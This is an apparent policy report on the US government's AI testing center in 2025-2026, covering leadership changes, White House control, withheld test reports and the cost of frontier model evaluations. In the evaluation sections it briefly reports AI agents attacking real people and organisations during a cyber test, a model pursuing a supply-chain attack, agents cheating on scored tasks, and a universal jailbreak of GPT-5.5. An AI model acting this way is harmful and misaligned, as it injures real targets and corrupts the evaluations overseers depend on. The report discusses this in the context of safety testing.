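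His reasoning holds up well, and the administration seems to have done roughly what he asked by sparing technical staff. This means the loss he feared did not happen, so the events of 2025 can't show how bad it would have been. He exaggerated when he called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe", since the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security also have experts on such weapons.

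In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2025) argued that the government already had too few AI specialists, and that mass dismissals would remove some of them and make others hesitate to apply. Biden's administration had planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts in the year to September 2025, and by October 2024 it reported hiring 250 AI practitioners.

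Frazier also answered a possible defence of the plan, that removing cautious staff would speed up AI progress. He wrote that NIST mainly carries out policies that others in the administration set. The June renaming supports his point, because Lutnick changed the institute's priorities by giving it new instructions, apparently without first replacing its technical staff.

His estimate of the damage was too high. He treated the reported plan as one that Trump had announced, and described the 497 people at risk as AI experts, comparing them with the 205 people who received doctorates in AI in 2022. Most of the 497 worked on semiconductors or in other parts of NIST. Probably 30 or fewer worked at the institute, although losing them would still have removed most of the government's specialists in testing frontier models.

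Frazier named state regulation as one of three developments to watch, and thought it would speed up if states saw the federal government losing expertise. By June 2025 Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and 260 state lawmakers from every state had objected to it. States clearly wanted to regulate, but the dispute over the ban grew without the mass loss of AI staff that Frazier expected, so the February plan can't have been the main cause of the dispute.

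He also expected the dismissed experts to cluster at a few companies or start their own. The institute's staff apparently remained in place, so there was no such group to track. People who left other parts of NIST may have done the same on a smaller scale, but the personnel data do not record where they went.

Congressional Democrats wrote to the department in February, March and April. In their April letter, they asked how layoffs would affect NIST's role in international AI standards. They also warned that layoffs would lead scientists to leave voluntarily. That warning proved more accurate than the fear of mass dismissals, although low pay and the hiring freeze also contributed to the agency's staff losses.

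Congress did more through its budget than through new legislation. It rejected the cut the administration wanted for NIST in FY2026 and kept the center's $10 million. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, introduced a bill on March 18, 2025, to stop NIST from laying off staff or dismissing career employees without cause until Congress passed a full-year budget for FY2026. Eight months later, the bill had not moved beyond her committee, according to Congress.wiki (2025). Congress passed that budget in January 2026, so the protection would have ended then even if the bill had become law.

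## Leadership, publication and White House oversight in 2026

The US center's appropriation stayed at $10 million throughout 2026. That year, the center lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish test results, and the White House gave security agencies the lead on a large part of the center's subject area.

### Two directors gone by July

In April the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of the center. The White House removed him after four days, according to Transformer. The Associated Press described this as a firing in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, but a Wall Street Journal story, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials traced the decision to the administration's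 feud with Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, was already advising the department's deputy secretary. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. His experience was mainly in managing government science, not in testing AI models.

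The department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20. An official claimed that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had reportedly spent recent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, which gives the claim some support. If the official was right, the center had no long-term leader even while Fall was director.

Raman became acting director, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, the Associated Press found the post still vacant. Raman has to run both the center and the rest of NIST. An acting head can continue existing work, but has less standing to start a long project or to fight another agency over who does the testing.

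Even with Fall in post, the center had little influence on the government's main decisions about frontier models. Officials imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities. The outcome depended more on a contest among people the president listens to, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A permanent director might not have changed that. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, also seems to have had less influence than some of the others.

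### The agreements that left the website

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced the center's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

The announcement disappeared from the department's website the same month, and the department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had instructed the center to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

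Removing the announcement did not cancel the agreements, and neither report mentions any company or official ending one. But the three companies had just agreed to share unreleased models with the body, and its inability to keep the announcement online gave them reason to wonder how far it spoke for the government.

### What the June order assigned

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. The order assigns the main tasks to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian systems. It does not name the center.

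| Task | Who is responsible | Part for Commerce or NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Run a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs | Treasury, consulting NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None stated |
| Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems | CISA | None stated |
| Develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST's director |
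| Decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | Director of NSA, consulting other officials | None stated |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to those models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST's director |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using the section to require a licence to release models.

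An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. The order's 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from its public release as Engadget described, so officials could see a model considerably more than 30 days before the public does.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so much of the center's work falls outside it. The center remains responsible for biological and chemical risks, most testing of foreign models, and voluntary guidance. According to NIST's own page, the center also leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cyber risks. The order creates a classified process, which can in principle coexist with that role.

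In practice, the two groups' work overlaps. Some administration officials complained that the order told a new group to do what the center was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times version of the Journal's story. A developer close to launching a model now faces two government testers, only one of which can get that model designated as a covered frontier model. The order also provided no dedicated funding.

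A second document from the same week supports the same conclusion. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, to 15 officials, including the secretaries of energy and the treasury but not the secretary of commerce.

The three agencies may still need the center's help. The NSA has deep expertise in cybersecurity, but the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House has since begun to reverse the cuts. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported in November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, with the usual hiring limits waived. The article mentioned no such waiver for the center.

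Fall's resignation had one helpful side effect. The order routes Commerce's advice through the director of NIST, who has also been the center's acting head since July. How much this matters depends on the framework. The White House finalized it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In July, Transformer relayed reports that the center would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for models, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the framework.

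### What stopped in June and what went on

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. A White House spokeswoman did not directly address the instruction but said the whole administration was working closely together.

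The halt covered published assessments of models and was narrower than some later descriptions suggest. The center kept testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies, and two sources told Transformer in July that its research was also continuing. The center seems to have kept issuing guidance. NIST has announced the center's recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and the title includes "Super Intelligence", a term the administration adopted only at the end of September, so the announcement probably dates from then or later.

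The halt was also supposed to be temporary, but it had no clear end date. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create the testing process and framework. If officials meant the halt to last only until then, it should have ended in August, when the White House finalized the framework. If "implemented" means the new system is running smoothly, the halt could last for years.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected within three weeks in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's effort to secure critical systems and wanted the NSA and the center to work together, but he argued that the halt would deprive researchers and companies of useful findings, particularly on Chinese models. He cited the center's report on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models,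 which had helped American businesses avoid them.

He asked the two officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible", which allows for secrecy where security requires it. The headline of his press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is blunter than the letter. Budd read the order too broadly when he wrote that it let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order lets the director decide which models are covered, but leaves sharing to the agencies that run the process.

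Budd's letter shows that at least one senator asked about the halt in June, although the Associated Press reported that Congress's first questions came in August.

NIST has completed and published at least one assessment since the reported instruction. On November 24 the center's page listed a report on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. The listing still calls the center CAISI, so staff probably wrote it before the October renaming, though NIST may have put it online later.

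This is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press's statement on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research. The report on GLM-5.2 may have come out in the following two weeks, but it seems more likely that officials made an exception for Chinese models. Such reports reveal nothing about an American company's unreleased products, and they support the administration's case that American AI is better and safer. An exception would also give Budd much of what he wanted.

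Publication has therefore resumed for at least one Chinese model, but there is no sign that it has resumed for American ones. The lack of reports on American models matters more than the number of reports suggests, because the center may be one of very few outside bodies with access to those models before release, whereas anyone can download and test an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

### A third name and a new task force

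On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and on websites wherever the law allowed, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The center became CAISSI in October. Unlike the June 2025 renaming, this one did not substantially change the center's tasks.

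Five days after signing the order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel agency. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

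The force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its reported charter, the force is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The deadline is February 1, 2027, if the 120 days began with the October 4 announcement, or later if they began with a subsequent formal order.

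Two of these subjects, standards and the risks of advanced models, are the center's specialties. The force could use the center as its technical staff or recommend giving the work to someone else. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether his role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

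The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 leaves the center's role just as unclear. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if companies are encouraged to choose their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can't dismiss a government tester whose findings it dislikes, as it can an auditor, though it can stop cooperating with the tester as long as access is voluntary.

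### Reporting to the White House

On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. If that is right, the plan goes back to the spring, around the time the White House removed Burns. A White House official said instead that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Both officials had an interest in their version, since the Commerce account presents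 the department as a willing partner and the White House account blames it.

The Associated Press partly supported this account on November 8. Two former government officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. Staff could do so while keeping their desks, employer and official supervisor at NIST, so informal reporting is not the same as a transfer. The two reports make it likely that the White House now directs some of the center's work. They do not establish that the three officials have moved, and no later report has confirmed the move.

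One of the two intended supervisors, Cairncross, has since left; the administration announced his departure on November 19. Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, but she can't serve until the Senate confirms her. Clayton is acting National Cyber Director in the meantime, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

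If the October plan still stands, the center's senior officials would answer partly to the head of the US intelligence agencies, but that arrangement may change. On November 25 the White House announced that it would reorganize its cyber policy teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, though the announcement, as MeriTalk described it, did not cover the center.

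An informal arrangement is easy to change, and it leaves unclear who is responsible. If a White House official asks for a test and Raman wants the staff to do something else, the staff have two superiors and no written rule for which one to follow. Congress would also find it harder to learn who decided to withhold a report, because White House advisers testify less readily than agency heads.

### More influence or less independence

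Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice was concerned by the choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the Super Intelligence Force. He thought it showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided secretly at the executive's discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

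Political control could also work against a company. Before Trump signed the June order, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Engadget that an opaque process would let an administration block a model for political reasons while citing security. Burns's removal makes this worry more concrete, since some officials linked it to a quarrel with one developer. Published test results would offer some protection against both kinds of interference, because outsiders could compare the government's decision with the evidence.

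There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The withholding of reports is better documented, though only unnamed sources have described the instruction to withhold them. Officials can still get accurate information from a report withheld from the public, but an altered report would mislead them too.

Supporters of the new arrangement expect proximity to Trump to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They also have a reasonable argument about influence, because the center tested an important model in the spring while in the Commerce Department, and the people who decided what to do about that model seem to have paid little attention. An official who works beside them might at least be present when they decide. The British institute's letter to Burnham is an encouraging precedent, except that Burnham asked for publication, while the White House reportedly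 stopped it.

The argument about money is weaker. The White House requested $27 million for FY2027 months before the reported change in reporting lines, and Congress will decide the funding. The incoming Democratic majorities may be less willing to fund a center they see as an arm of the White House, or they may attach publication conditions to any increase.

In early June OpenAI called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities, which suggests that not all of the industry wants weaker testing. The Journal reported that the company had also talked with administration officials about preserving the center's power. OpenAI has its own reasons to support the center, having worked with it since the Biden administration. A civilian tester with no power over releases also threatens OpenAI's launch dates less than a security agency that might declare a model dangerous. David Sacks,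 then a White House adviser on AI, worried about delays regardless of who did the testing.

Any gain in influence would also reduce the center's capacity, since the three officials would have less time for testing and the center was not hiring at the end of September.

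## What money and staff change in model evaluation

For many tests of a frontier model, staff time costs more than computing power. At UK AISI's published prices, the computing for a set of short cyber tests on one model costs about $7,800, which is what the US center would pay one specialist for about six days of work. The exceptions are tests made of very long tasks, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to run. An institute that skips these tests or cuts them short may underestimate what a model can do.

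### The stages of an evaluation

The entries below cover a hypothetical case in which a government institute tests the cyber abilities of a model that a company plans to release in a month. Most are estimates because the institutes' reports do not give costs for each stage.

| Stage | People | Time | Computing power | What goes first when resources fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Lawyers, security staff, a senior tester | Months for a new developer, days for each later model | Almost none | Secure handling of versions without safeguards |
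| Choice of risk | Senior scientists, officials with clearances | Days or weeks | None | Risks that need scarce experts |
| Task design | Subject experts, engineers | Months, sometimes over a year | A little, for trial runs | New and difficult tasks |
| Running the model | Engineers | Days or weeks | Nearly all of it | Repeat attempts and long runs |
| Expert grading | Subject experts, engineers | Days or weeks | Some, if software does a first reading | Reading what the model did |
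| Report to the developer | The testers | Days | Almost none | A second test after the developer's repairs |
| Publication | Testers, editors, security reviewers | Days or weeks | None | Details of method, then the whole report |

An access agreement is expensive to negotiate but covers many models. The US center, CAISI, says its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Testing in those settings and handling versions without safeguards both require engineers who can keep an unreleased model secure. An institute without such engineers may have to use the public version. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center is also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential. Better methods for doing this could make access cheaper for both institutes and developers.

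Choosing which risk to test for takes only a few people, but they need to know what other agencies are worried about. The US center learns this from its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government. A short-staffed institute will probably keep its cyber tests, which software can partly score, and drop its biology or chemistry tests.

Task design is much slower. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the US center under a partnership announced 20 months earlier. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts compiled its 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. If each question took three hours to write and check, the set would have taken one person about a year. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which usually answered questions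 even when they identified the information as potentially useful for harm. A test made only of openly harmful requests would not reveal this pattern.

Much of this work has to be repeated, because developers train models on material that can include published tests. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need tests the models have never seen. Evaluation methods are also unsettled. In November the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

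Engineers need to make sure that a low test score reflects the model and not a mistake in the setup. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on cloud computers with advanced Nvidia chips. Its staff reproduced the developer's score on a public science test before relying on their other results. A hurried team could skip that check and report a weakness that the model doesn't have.

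Engineers must also stop the model from doing harm during the test. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task, had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on, and has since changed its security. The incident happened even though AISI has more technical staff than the US center, so smaller institutes that copy its tests with fewer engineers are also at risk.

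Software can score many cyber tasks by checking whether the agent found a hidden piece of text. But the agent may have found it by cheating, which UK AISI saw in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the record of the run and decide whether the success counts. AISI has released free tools that help with this reading, but a person still has to interpret the result.

Reporting a flaw to the developer takes little time and can lead to repairs before release. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An institute needs time for a second test to confirm that a repair worked.

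Evaluations of two Chinese models show how long the later stages take. CAISI (2026) completed a broad assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the model's release, and published it on July 17. The following week, the British and American institutes published a joint report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 only seven days after its release.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only one simulated network attack and a benchmark of 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. The two institutes attributed this narrow selection to the way the model was hosted, so it is not evidence of a staff shortage. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was less precise than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark. A staff shortage that limited testing would have a similar effect.

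### The British briefing on test budgets

Every test of an AI agent limits how long the agent can work. Testers often set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. In July 2026, UK AISI published *More compute, more capability*, a briefing on what happens when testers raise the limit. Its main conclusion was that cheap tests can understate what the newest models can do, especially in cyber work.

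The researchers gave each model a range of budgets and recorded how its score changed. They tracked its overall success, how reliably it solved tasks, how many tokens it needed and the hardest task it could finish. The tests covered cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The Decoder lists GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 among the models tested.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Result with the larger budget |
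|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizon, most capable models | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million | About 14 hours, up from about 2 |
| Cyber time horizon, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | About 4 hours, up from about 40 minutes |
| Software engineering | 1 million | 10 million | About 25% better |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | Up to 5 million | About 22% better |
| Health questions | Usual budget | Larger | No further gain |

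A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It grows with the token budget because longer tasks use more tokens. Across 78 of the British institute's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

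The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of more tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon doubled in a little under two-thirds of the time. An institute that kept its old limit to save money would underestimate both the latest model's abilities and the speed of progress.

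UK AISI has more computing power than most institutes, so it has some interest in showing that large tests are worthwhile. But Irregular, a security company, also found higher success rates with larger budgets when it ran separate cyber tests for an earlier joint study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The evidence is weaker outside cyber work. The same study cited METR results suggesting the gains may not extend to all software tasks. In the July tests, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

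A low score can still be useful if the report gives the token budget, because readers can treat the score as a minimum. Without the budget, the score may mislead an official deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In the March study, AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as acknowledging that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

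### What the larger tests cost

In the March study, an attempt at one of the British cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the most expensive attempts used nearly all their tokens, they cost about $1.20 per million tokens. As an example, the table applies these prices to three tests of a single model, each with ten attempts per task.

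| Test | Attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 78 short cyber tasks, up to 50 million tokens each | 780 | About $7,800, and under $46,800 at most |
| One simulated network attack, up to 100 million tokens | 10 | Up to about $1,200 |
| 20 long programming tasks, up to 1 billion tokens each | 200 | Up to about $240,000 |

The last row is a hypothetical test based on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs. On this benchmark, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

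Limiting the number of tokens per attempt saves little money on short tasks. Even if a limit of 2.5 million tokens cut the cost of an attempt to a twentieth, the institute would save about $7,400 per model, less than the cost of one specialist for six days. It would also miss the successes that appear only in longer attempts. For the US center, repeating the long programming test on ten models a year would cost up to $2.4 million, almost a quarter of its annual appropriation. The newest models may cost more per token, although developers can also provide free access.

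Good engineers can reduce testing costs. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure usually falls as the budget grows, then rises when agents are stuck, so testers can look for the budget at which it is lowest. UK AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where a result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Outside researchers can make similar savings. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, to cap spending on each run and calculate the cost of each solved task.

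### The 32-step network attack

An institute needs steady funding even when individual test runs are cheap. One example is The Last Ones, a test UK AISI uses to measure whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack on its own. Experts built a simulated company network for it, with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

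No model the institute tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts. By July four publicly released American models had also completed it, and the best succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

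Even ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in three of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. With 40 attempts and the same share of successes, the interval would narrow to roughly 18% to 45%. Fewer attempts also make rare successes easy to miss. A tester who had run only three of Kimi K3's ten attempts, picked at random, would have had a 70% chance of reporting that it could not complete the attack.

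The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Success therefore suggests that a model could attack a small, poorly defended company, but it is little evidence that the model could attack a well-defended one. Adding realistic defences would take more expert work, as would replacing the test when it becomes too easy. That may happen soon if the best models already reach step 28 on average. The institute also has a simulation of an industrial control system, which GPT-5.5 and all earlier models failed to complete.

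An institute that built one good test and then lost its designers could keep running it for a while, at about $1,200 per model, but it would learn less each time. The US center has avoided some of the cost of developing tests by working with Britain, as in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which used The Last Ones.

### Published assessments in 2025 and 2026

If one counts only reports whose main purpose is to assess named models, the gap in published output is smaller than the gap in funding. The US center published at least five such reports in 2025 and 2026, and UK AISI had published six by October 26, 2026. Both totals include their joint report.

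| Year | US center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Several DeepSeek models; Kimi K2 Thinking | Three Claude models, in one report |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2; Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5; GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in one report; Kimi K3, with the US center; GPT-6 Astra |

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so CAISI's report on it may date from early 2026. The British count depends more on the definition. It leaves out at least ten posts from 2026 that tested models mainly to study a method or a behaviour, such as cheating, sabotage of safety research or escape from a test environment. Including them would more than double the count. The count also omits AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which combined two years of tests on many models and was the institute's main publication on model capabilities that year.

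The American and British reports differ more in which models they assess than in number. All five American reports assess Chinese models after their release, using American models for comparison. Four of the six British reports are about American models, and at least one of those, in 2025, included a version that was not yet public. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out five to six weeks after officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing assessments, so the exception for Chinese models must have begun by mid-July.

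Where the two institutes tested the same model separately, their results agreed fairly well. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models.

Published reports are also a poor measure of how much testing the US center (CAISI) does. CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but it had published about five assessments, including two with the British institute in 2024. A larger staff might have written up more of the rest, but agreements with developers and official secrecy would have kept some of them private anyway.

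UK AISI's wider output is much larger. It published about 40 posts in the first ten months of 2026, most of them on research methods, free tools, safeguards and partnerships. Its additional staff probably make the most visible difference here, because a small team that has to test every new model has little time to study how to test better.

### Credits in developers' system cards

Developers report a model's risks and test results in a system card, which can reveal work that an institute has not published. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center.

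The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports the part of this claim about the UK. It has three sections on work by UK AISI, covering the model's alignment, how well people can monitor its reasoning, and its safeguards. Only the safeguards section is an obvious place to report vulnerabilities, so the other two may not describe any.

The contents list of the GPT-5.6 card has no heading for the US center, but this is weak evidence that the card does not credit it. In the GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published in April, the US center had its own section on cyber tests, next to those for UK AISI and Irregular, under a fourth-level heading. The GPT-5.6 list stops at the third level and shows the 11 pages on cyber capabilities as a single entry, so a similar section would not appear in it.

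Anthropic's launch material for Fable also credits the British institute, whose testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. According to Transformer's reading, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits nothing to the US center. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic added a credit to "CAIS" for its part in a biology test, probably meaning the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, whose initials are easy to confuse with the US center's. The correction shows that a developer can leave out a contributor by mistake.

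If Transformer is right about GPT-5.6, money is an unlikely explanation. The center's annual funding was the same in July as in April, when OpenAI credited it. Its place in the government's testing process and its freedom to publish had changed between those months. It may also have tested GPT-5.6 and given the results only to officials.

### What the comparison can show

The two institutes differ in several ways besides money and staff, and each difference affects what the public sees.

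| Difference | Likely effect on the published record |
|---|---|
| Access | Both test unreleased models, but the versions and the time each receives may differ. |
| Mandate | The US center has instructions to assess foreign models, which helps explain its reports on Chinese ones. |
| Clearances | Tests that use secret knowledge may produce important results that neither institute can publish. |
| Permission to publish | A completed American assessment can remain private even when the staff have written it up. |

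The comparison shows that outsiders learn more about American models from the British institute than from the American one, and that a government body with more than 100 technical staff can test leading models while developing methods and tools. It can't show how many of these results came from the larger budget, or whether the US center would publish as much if Congress gave it the same money.

Changes over time within each institute are also evidence against a simple link between budgets and the number of reports. The British institute published one assessment of named models in 2025 and five in the first ten months of 2026, although the government had promised to hold the institute's funding steady. Some of the increase came from a decision to report on models individually instead of combining their results.

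Money and staff are more strongly linked to the quality of a single test. More attempts reduce uncertainty, larger token budgets reveal successes that smaller ones miss, and expert readers can catch cheating. These effects can be seen without comparing two countries. If Congress raises the US center's budget, the number of risks it tests and the precision of its results will be better signs of improvement than the number of reports it publishes.

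### Who else could test the models

Developers already do most of the testing, and they have far more computing power than the institutes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, this one kind of test on one family of models would cost about $1.05 million, or a tenth of the US center's annual appropriation.

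The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that companies need much better security and should test their models' cyber capabilities even more than outside evaluators do, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He is right that the company is best placed to find and fix a fault early. But a developer has a financial reason to stop looking once a model seems safe enough to sell, and the GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in the developer's safeguards.

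Private evaluators avoid some of this conflict. OpenAI's system cards include work by Irregular and by Apollo Research, which tested whether models deliberately hide their abilities. METR's software tasks made up most of the data behind the British finding on task length and token use. These groups can specialise and hire without civil service rules. But they too depend on developers for early access, and a company can choose a different evaluator next time. They also can't normally use classified information about weapons.

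Universities and independent laboratories can test public models with little outside help. The joint Kimi K3 assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides an open set of simulated networks similar in purpose to the British ones. In its tests, frontier systems completed some realistic attacks, but their performance varied widely between runs. Open tests let others check the results, but they become less useful if the answers enter a model's training data.

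Intelligence agencies have secret knowledge that private groups lack, and the June 2026 order gave the National Security Agency a leading role in cyber testing. Transformer notes that the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Its specialists would probably be better than the US center's at testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon. But analysts cited by Hindustan Times thought the sharing of results with the public and other researchers would probably end if security agencies took more control.

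Others can therefore do many of the individual tasks. Scale's work on DualChem suggests one possible arrangement, in which the government chooses the risk and a company supplies the people to build the test. Fenkell said the government would still have to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. To do that well, it needs its own staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, even if it contracts out the work.

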